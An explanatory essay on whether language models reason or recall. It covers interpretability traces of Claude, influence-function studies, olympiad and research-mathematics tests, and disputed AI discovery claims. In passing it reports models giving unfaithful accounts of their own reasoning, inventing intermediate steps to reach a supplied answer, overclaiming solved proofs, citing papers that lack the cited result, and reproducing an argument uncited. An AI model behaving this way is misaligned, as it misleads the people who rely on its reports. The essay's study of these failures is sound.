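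Lindsey and colleagues found something similar, though more organised, when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the answer at around 92. The other works out only the last digit, using a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and that promotes answers ending in 5. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate that is off by less than five is enough to pick out 95.

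When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had got the answer, it said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and added the tens. This is the method taught in school, but the researchers found no sign of it in the trace. As with the hidden hints, a model's explanation of how it reached an answer can be a plausible description of how people do the task.

The feature for 6 and 9 stores one entry of the single-digit addition table, so in a narrow sense the sceptics are right that Claude has memorised part of the answer. But Claude also uses the entry when no sum is written out. The feature was active in a list of references, where the model had to supply the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959 + 36 is 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model's answer changed to 1998.

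This procedure is general only to a degree. The last-digit path works for any pair of numbers in any context where the model detects that addition is needed, but the estimate of the sum also has to be close enough, which becomes harder as the numbers grow. A stored table of last digits is also specific to base 10. That would fit GPT-4's trouble with base 9, although Lindsey and colleagues studied a different model.

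### Steps that the model doesn't write down

In the same study, Claude correctly completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the state's capital, or it could have relied on a stored connection between Dallas and Austin.

The trace showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that promote naming a capital, it gave words that weren't capitals. They then replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar question about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

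The model also had a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, and it used both routes at once. Describing its one-word answer as only reasoning or only recall would therefore be incomplete.

Lindsey and colleagues also studied how Claude writes rhymes. Given a first line ending in "grab it", it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had started the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it. In 25 other poems, they inserted either "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word, and 70% of the new lines ended with the inserted word. A model that predicts one word at a time can evidently prepare for a word several places ahead. However, the researchers found such planning in only about half the poems they examined. The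 model may not have planned the others, or the method may have missed the plan.

#### Reading unspoken words

In July 2026, Anthropic published a larger study of unwritten steps, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Its main tool, the Jacobian lens, links activations in the middle of the model to words that the model might produce later. For each layer $\ell$, the researchers computed

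$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the list of activations in that layer at token $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the list in the last layer at the same token or a later one. The fraction measures how much a small change in the first list alters the second, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over positions in a thousand texts. From $J_\ell$ they obtained one pattern of activations for each token in the vocabulary. An active "spider" pattern means that the model is disposed to mention spiders if the occasion arises.

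In one test, researchers asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The "spider" pattern became active in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced this pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the expected new answer in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

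The "spider" pattern might already contain some "8", so swapping it could simply insert a new answer. To check this, the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier, by about 17% of the model's depth, so the model seems to represent the concept first and derive the answer from it. In the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate results 21 and 42 and then the answer, 49, reached the top of the readout in that order.

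The study also shows that finding a feature in a model isn't enough to tell whether the model uses it. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped the "Spanish" pattern for "French". Claude then said the language was French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. A probe would have found "Spanish" in all three tasks, although the model used that pattern only in the first two.

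In a broader experiment, the researchers suppressed the ten most active of these patterns at every token. With the heaviest suppression, accuracy on the two-step questions dropped to near zero. Sonnet 4.5 also did worse on school mathematics problems, and its score fell much more when it had to answer immediately than when it could write out its steps. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, hardly changed.

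### Which documents an answer depends on

Researchers can also trace an answer back to the training text. Influence functions estimate how much an answer depends on a particular document, without the retraining that counterfactual memorisation requires:

$$\text{influence}(d) \approx \nabla \log p(a \mid q)^{\top} \, H^{-1} \, \nabla \log p(d)$$

The first factor is the direction that makes answer $a$ to question $q$ more probable, and the last is the direction in which training on document $d$ moves the parameters. $H$ describes how the training loss curves around the current parameters, and corrects for some parameters being easier to move than others. The influence is high if training on $d$ would also make $a$ more likely.

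In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Laura Ruis and colleagues studied two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They ranked five million training documents by their influence on the models' answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple maths problems, such as finding the slope of a line between two points.

The 500 most influential documents often contained the answer to a factual question but hardly ever the answer to a mathematical one, even though many of the mathematical answers occurred elsewhere in the five million documents. For mathematical questions, the influential documents more often showed how to do that kind of calculation, with a formula or a piece of code. A document that helped with one slope problem also tended to help with others, while each factual question depended on its own set of documents.

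This is what one would expect if the models recalled facts but had learned a method for the calculations. The result fits both template matching and a general procedure, because documents that show how to find a slope would help with either. The five million documents were a small sample of the training text, so they may not have included the most influential document for a given answer. But the same sample was used for both kinds of question, so its size doesn't explain why the results for the two kinds differed.

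### How much the methods leave out

The most complete explanations come from the smallest networks. Nanda and colleagues could account for nearly everything their network did because it had one layer and one task. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small part of what the model was doing. The published cases are successes, so they don't show how often a model reasons in two steps.

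Some interventions also work only when researchers make features stronger than they normally are. In one experiment, researchers prompted Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym in the right language each time, but only when the new features were several times stronger than normal. At that strength, a feature might have effects that it never has in ordinary use.

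The Jacobian lens detects only concepts that have a one-token name, and it doesn't show how they relate to each other. Swapping number words worked poorly, either because the model handles small numbers elsewhere or because the lens looks for them in the wrong form. Most of the evidence about commercial models comes from Anthropic's studies of its own models. Anthropic has released code for the newer method, though, and *J-Space*, a post on the website Hugging Face, tries to reproduce a small example on an open model.

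### What this means for the three claims

The evidence counts most strongly against the version of the parrot claim that says nothing inside a language model tracks the situation its text describes. Othello-GPT tracks the board, and editing its internal representation of the board changes its moves. Similarly, changing Claude's features for Texas changes its answer to a question about Texas. The evidence also counts against the idea that models only combine forms of words, since the same features for "small" and "opposite" were active in three languages that share few or no tokens.

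The Othello-GPT result doesn't address the claim that models have no communicative intent. It also doesn't refute the octopus argument, because nobody showed Othello-GPT a disc. The model's internal board has the right structure, but Bender and Koller could say that it stands for a game only because the researchers interpret it that way.

Memorisation fails as a general account of how models produce answers, because a lookup table has no intermediate step where one could replace "Texas" with "California". A reader commenting on Inference Magazine's article objects that a model is still a lookup table, since each input leads to a fixed output before any randomness is added. That definition is too broad, because it also covers a pocket calculator, which computes its answers.

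The traced circuits don't rule out a narrower version of the claim. Inference Magazine quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who says that language models have a "bank of solution programs" and fetch the right one for each puzzle. This is template matching, and such a bank would contain circuits for addition, rhymes and state capitals. These are all familiar tasks, so the traces can't show whether a model can put together a new method when no stored one fits.

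Some of these findings support the Clever Hans claim. The direct link from Dallas to Austin lets the model reach the right answer without working out the state. Lindsey and colleagues also traced a case in which Claude started from an answer it had been given and invented an intermediate result that led to it. Such traces could reveal cues that no tester had thought to remove. Sonnet 4.5 kept its MMLU score after losing nearly all its ability to answer two-step questions without writing anything down, which weakens the case for treating benchmark scores as evidence of reasoning. But the same experiment counts against the view that models rely on cues for everything. If Sonnet 4.5 had been answering the two-step questions from surface cues, suppressing the intermediate concepts shouldn't have made it fail them.

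## Problems with no published answer

A model can't recall an answer that nobody had written down when its training ended. If it solves such a problem, researchers can rule out recall without searching the training data for leaked answers. New problems also test models beyond the familiar tasks whose circuits researchers have traced.

Success on a new problem still leaves other explanations open. The model may have filled a familiar template with new details. Someone may have published the answer in a place where the testers didn't look. A person may have steered the model towards the solution. The developer may also have tried thousands of problems and announced only the successes. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem and gets 100 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

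$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

Recall can't explain that success either, but someone or something had to tell the right attempt from the wrong ones, and if a person did this, they deserve part of the credit.

### Olympiad proofs

Mathematical olympiads supply new problems every year. The USA Mathematical Olympiad has six, and each needs a full proof. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave the March 2025 problems to reasoning models, starting within hours of the problems' release. Four experts with olympiad experience marked the proofs, with two assigned to each problem.

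Seven of the eleven models eventually tested scored below 5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 10.3 points out of 42, the best result among models available before the problems became public. A version of DeepSeek-R1 from late May got 12.6, but by then the problems had been online for two months.

A new problem with a numerical answer rules out recall, but a model can often still get the answer by working out a few small cases and guessing that the pattern continues. Leading models were already matching top contestants on the AIME, where every answer is a whole number. Petrov and colleagues found the models guessing this way in their proofs too, where it earns no credit. The models also called crucial steps trivial and nearly always claimed to have solved the problem. On one problem, Alibaba's QwQ correctly worked out that all even numbers satisfied the conditions, then gave "2" as its final answer,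 apparently because its training had rewarded single answers in a box.

The researchers also tried using language models as markers, and gave them the marking scheme and a correct solution. The next table shows the difference for four of the models.

| Model | Points from human markers (out of 42) | Points from o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, May version | 12.6 | 18.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 19.6 |
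| QwQ | 1.2 | 23.8 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 19.5 |

The choice of grader matters as much as whether the problems are new. If o3-mini had been the only grader, the best of these four models would have ranked last, and QwQ, one of the two worst, would have ranked first.

Four months later, at the International Mathematical Olympiad of July 2025, an advanced version of Google DeepMind's Gemini and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42, just enough for a gold medal. The olympiad's coordinators marked DeepMind's solutions, while OpenAI asked three former medallists to mark its model's work. OpenAI published the proofs, so others could check them.

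These results make the low scores from March a poor guide to what language models can do, though neither system was the version available to the public at the time. The results are strong evidence against recall but weaker evidence against template matching, because olympiad problems are designed to be solvable with techniques that a well-prepared student knows, and the web has thousands of worked solutions to earlier problems. Human gold medallists have usually studied many of those solutions too.

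### Puzzles designed to be unfamiliar

François Chollet thinks language models fetch stored solution programs. In 2019 he designed a test, ARC-AGI, that was meant to be unsolvable that way. In each task of the first two versions, the system receives a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid in a pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The rule varies from task to task.

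ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, changed the format in March 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) presents small interactive environments that resemble video games but come without instructions. The system has to experiment to find out what its actions do and what the goal is. People can solve all the environments. The score depends partly on how many actions a system needs compared with a person, so a system that tries everything at random scores very low.

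The best model at the launch scored 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and on 3 September ARC Prize reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra, each with a different harness, the program that passes each screen to the model and each action back. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which works the same way for every company's model and which ARC Prize uses for comparisons. It scored 99.9% with a harness that used features OpenAI had designed for managing what the model keeps from earlier steps.

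The same model, Astra, scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other, so the difference does not show progress from one model to the next. It probably reflects how well Astra could use what it had already found out. Similarly, a small model completed a million moves of the Tower of Hanoi once another program gave it the current position before each move. Neither harness gave Astra the answers, so the choice between them hardly affects the case against recall. It matters more for deciding how much of the performance to credit to the model alone.

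Template matching is harder to exclude. ARC Prize doesn't publish the environments behind these scores, but it has released examples, so developers have been able to practise on similar games since March. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that even carefully built puzzles can lose their value once training data targets them. Earlier versions showed signs of this. ARC Prize gives models the grids as digits, and in 2025 it noticed that Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the digits by ARC's colours for them, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours.

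That remark shows that the model knew the format, but not that it knew the answers, and each hidden grid still had its own rule. But a test of how a system handles unfamiliar problems becomes easier when the system has practised that type of problem, and such practice may explain part of the rise from 0.50% to 62.7%. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes ARC-AGI-3 as the first major change of format since 2019. A model's score just after a change of format is therefore better evidence of how it handles unfamiliar problems than its score six months later.

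### Solved problems that looked open

Research mathematics partly avoids this difficulty, because nobody designed the problems to fit a format. It has a different weakness, which became obvious in October 2025.

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom lists them on a website with their status. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Kevin Weil, an OpenAI manager, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. Bloom called this "a dramatic misinterpretation". His site lists a problem as open when he doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed.

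The researchers admitted the mistake and deleted most of the posts. Finding those papers was useful, since old results can be scattered and use different terms, but GPT-5 hadn't solved the problems itself. The mistake was discovered quickly because GPT-5 had pointed to the papers. If a model had written out a proof memorised from an obscure journal without naming the source, the proof could have passed for original research. Even when an expert believes a problem is open, the training text may contain an answer.

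The research institute Epoch AI has since compiled a set of 68 open Erdős problems as part of FrontierMath, its collection of very hard mathematics tests. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%) within a fixed budget, and Epoch reports five solved (7%) across all attempts. These figures are informative because the total number of problems is known. The headline "AI solves five open Erdős problems" would also be accurate, but it would leave out the 63 that were not solved.

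### Ten unpublished proofs

To be confident that nobody has published an answer, a tester can ask people for their unpublished results. In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues did this in *First Proof* with ten questions from their own research. They encrypted the answers and let anyone try the questions for a week, but they didn't grade the attempts or check how much help the models had received.

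Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) set much stricter rules for the next ten problems, in *First Proof Second Batch*. They asked mathematicians for problems with a proof of at most eight pages that had never been online. Contributors could show the problems to an AI system only if the provider had agreed to keep no data. The organisers dropped two candidates because a model in preliminary tests had found a published result that almost settled them. The models in those tests didn't solve any of the remaining ten.

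The organisers then ran four systems themselves, with one attempt per problem and no human input. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the others were academic programs that called commercial models many times. At least two experts refereed each solution without knowing which system had written it. For seven of the ten problems, at least one solution passed, as written or with minor corrections. A user with only one of the systems would probably have solved fewer.

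#### A paper band

Problem 2 shows how much new and old material a correct proof can contain. A Möbius band is a strip of paper given a half-twist and joined at the ends. If the strip is too short for its width, the ends can't be joined this way without the paper stretching or passing through itself. Richard Schwartz proved in an earlier paper, *The Optimal Paper Moebius Band*, that the strip must be more than √3 (about 1.73) times as long as it is wide.

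His proof uses "bends", straight lines that run across the twisted band from edge to edge. If the strip is 1 wide, each bend is at least 1 long. Schwartz proved that every such band has two bends that lie in the same plane at right angles without touching, roughly like the strokes of a T. A weaker bound than his then follows in a few lines:

1. A Möbius band has only one edge. For a strip of length $L$, the edge is a closed loop of length $2L$.
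2. The loop passes through both ends of the T's crossbar and the far end of its stem, so it is at least as long as the perimeter of the triangle with those three corners.
3. The triangle has a base of at least 1 and a height of at least 1, which gives

$$2L \ge 1 + 2\sqrt{1^2 + 0.5^2} = 1 + \sqrt{5}, \qquad L \ge 1.618$$

A more careful calculation, which takes account of how far the bends slant, raises this to √3.

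For First Proof, Schwartz asked essentially the same question about bands made of flat triangles, under rules that allow distances inside a triangle to change. His theorem is about paper bands, which don't stretch or shrink, so it doesn't cover these. The solution also needed a construction of actual bands.

Three of the systems solved the problem, all proving the bound by adapting Schwartz's argument to the new kind of band. One followed his paper line by line in places, with the same T's and the same letters for the same objects, but never cited it. Another cited two older authors but not Schwartz. One referee, evidently Schwartz, wrote, "It is pretty shocking that mine is not." For the construction, two systems approximated a known smooth band with flat pieces. The third built a band from six triangles, which surprised the referees.

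The bound was therefore a new theorem based on an existing idea, while the six-triangle band seems to have been new in substance. The systems could download papers during the test, so they didn't need to remember Schwartz's proof, but they had to work out which of its steps still held under the new rules. The fourth system failed because it applied the old theorem to bands that the theorem doesn't cover, much as GPT-3.5 gave the old answer for the transparent bag of popcorn. These results are what one would expect from good and bad template matching, although adapting an eight-page argument is very different from putting new numbers into a word problem.

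#### Further from the literature

Other solutions relied less on a single source. On Problem 5, about equations with random noise, one system found a correct proof that took a different route from the human one and impressed the referees. Problem 3 concerned an inequality that depends on a probability $p$. One system proved it for $p = 2/k$ with $k$ at least 6, using a method the referees judged new.

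That system also failed to identify its main tool as a disguised case of the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, a well-known question about how many groups of numbers in a list must have a sum of at least zero. If it had, it could have used a published theorem to settle every $p$ up to $10^{-46}$. It invented the new method but missed this connection, which is the opposite of what we would expect from a system that works mainly by looking things up.

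The systems did best when a problem resembled published work. None made progress on Problem 4, in geometry. Referees often complained that solutions spelled out routine steps at length and skipped the hardest one as "standard", or cited papers that didn't contain the claimed result. The proofs of 2025 had the same fault. Bender's account of language models would also predict it, since a gap in a proof is easy to cover with the usual phrases. But the account doesn't explain the solutions in which the hardest step was correct.

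### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, sorted into 372 families of related results. The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question about how hard it is to approximate solutions to computing problems. It is not yet known how many of the results are correct and new, but if even a tenth are, they would be stronger evidence against recall than anything else in this section.

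According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. It published roughly one family of papers for every eleven problems, though a family can include several papers and needn't correspond to one problem. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing the total, which developers often leave out. But it didn't publish the prompts, so outsiders can't tell how much guidance they contained. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results followed one fixed procedure, but that there were exceptions, including a result on the Riemann zeta function, whose write-up a person edited.

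Many of the proofs come with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. This check is much more reliable than the judgment of a grader, who may be impressed by confident prose. But it shows only that the proof establishes the formal statement, so a mathematician still has to confirm that the statement matches the original problem. It also doesn't show whether someone had already proved the result.

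Within a day, on 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three papers because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and affected two others that relied on it. It also revised 14 others, and Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* lists faulty proofs, statements and citations among the reasons. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* explains that OpenAI found these problems itself. A company representative said about 50% of the results were published without full verification, so three withdrawals within a day don't establish the error rate across all 722 papers.

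Independent checking will be slow. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so hard to follow that he would have rejected it at once as a journal editor. The advisory group that OpenAI consulted hasn't endorsed the results.

*Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) avoids relying on a developer's selection by testing models on randomly chosen conjectures by human mathematicians. A random sample gives an estimate of how often a model succeeds on the kind of question mathematicians ask, though it can't show the best a model can do.

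### The disputed enzyme

Unpublished work can also reach a model through its users. A dispute over a biological result centres on this possibility. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) announced the result on 23 September and described Claude as making the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

Anthropic's biologists gave Claude five examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and asked for interesting new ones. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that 950 agents searched for 21 hours, collected 3,500 of the enzymes, and narrowed them down to 20. One agent found a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an unusual enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria. The pattern resembled CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a well-known method of gene editing. Nobody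 yet knows what the new system does. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, Anthropic said that earlier studies had identified the enzyme, and presented the repeats and a partner protein as new.

Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same system for four years and found the repeats and the protein more than a year earlier. The group hadn't published this, but Mestre had given Claude drafts of his dissertation and of a paper on the system. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he raised the possibility that Anthropic had trained later models on this material. Anthropic replied that it hadn't trained Claude on any users' conversations and that its biologists had no access to them.

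Mestre told CNN in an email, quoted by Scripps News, that he couldn't show that Anthropic had taken his work. He now thinks it more likely that Anthropic's scientists guided the search more than the announcement suggests. Anthropic didn't describe the exact prompts, so outsiders can't check this. Claude may also have drawn on a public source. Mestre is a co-inventor on a 2023 patent filing that includes the enzymes, and patent offices usually publish applications after 18 months. But a description of the enzyme alone wouldn't have told Claude about the repeats.

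*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, contains Anthropic's best evidence. Its session records show that Claude examined the DNA directly and remarked on the repeats, and the paper also reports signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA in general. This makes it plausible that Claude could notice the pattern without having read about it. It doesn't prove that Claude did, because a model that had read Mestre's drafts would have the same signals and might also have learned which genes were worth a closer look.

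Anthropic could measure the agents' ability to spot repeats by hiding invented ones beside other genes and counting how often the agents report them. It could also repeat the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre shared anything. If that model also found the system, his drafts couldn't be the explanation.

If Mestre is right about the dates, his group discovered the system first, whether or not Claude also discovered it. There is a similar dispute over OpenAI's claim to have solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. Information Age reports that two mathematicians who had been working on it alleged that OpenAI had used their data and ideas, which the company denies. First Proof's rule about providers that keep no data would have prevented both disputes.

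### Is a new combination a new idea?

A sceptic can accept that some of these answers were new but argue that the models only recombined what people had written. Bender has described their output as a remix. On this view, a proof can be new in the same way as a hand of cards that nobody has held before.

*Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) describes the First Proof problems as "genuinely novel mathematics", but some of the human proofs recombine known ideas, by their contributors' own account. The contributors of Problem 10 say they took an argument already known for groups and adapted it to a type of algebra, with difficult adjustments. The contributors of Problem 9 combined a trick from one author's doctoral work with a technique by two other mathematicians. "Once you mix all these ingredients, the proof is not too long," they wrote. A definition of research that excludes this kind of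 recombination would also exclude much of what mathematicians publish.

Recombination can also be very hard. Suppose a field has 1,000 standard techniques and a proof needs five of them in the right order. There are $1{,}000^5 = 10^{15}$ possible sequences, even before working out the details. Choosing sequences at random would almost never produce a proof, so a system that finds one within a day must have some way of telling which combinations are promising. That ability is much of what people call mathematical talent. Trying many combinations and discarding the failures can replace some of it, particularly when a program such as Lean can check the proofs, which is another reason to ask how many attempts a result took.

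A narrower version of the sceptic's reply is more interesting. It claims that models can adapt a closely related result but can't solve problems very different from what they have read. First Proof gives this some support, because the systems did best when a similar problem had already been published. But it doesn't show that people are better at unfamiliar problems, because the organisers chose problems that a person had already solved and that several models had just failed to solve. A fair comparison would also need problems chosen without regard to who could solve them.

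In nearly every case above, people also chose the question. The organisers of First Proof consider finding good conjectures and definitions at least as important as proving things, and they know of no experiment that would measure it. The enzyme search came closer to testing this than the mathematics did, because Claude had to decide what was interesting in the data, so it matters how much the prompts had already revealed.

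A more decisive test would be to train a model only on text from before a major discovery and see whether it makes the discovery. Physicists in 1904 had most of the ingredients of special relativity, which Einstein published the following year. If a model trained on the same material arrived at the theory, "recombination" would describe its achievement no better than Einstein's. A failure would be harder to interpret, because far less text survives from before 1905 than current models need for training.
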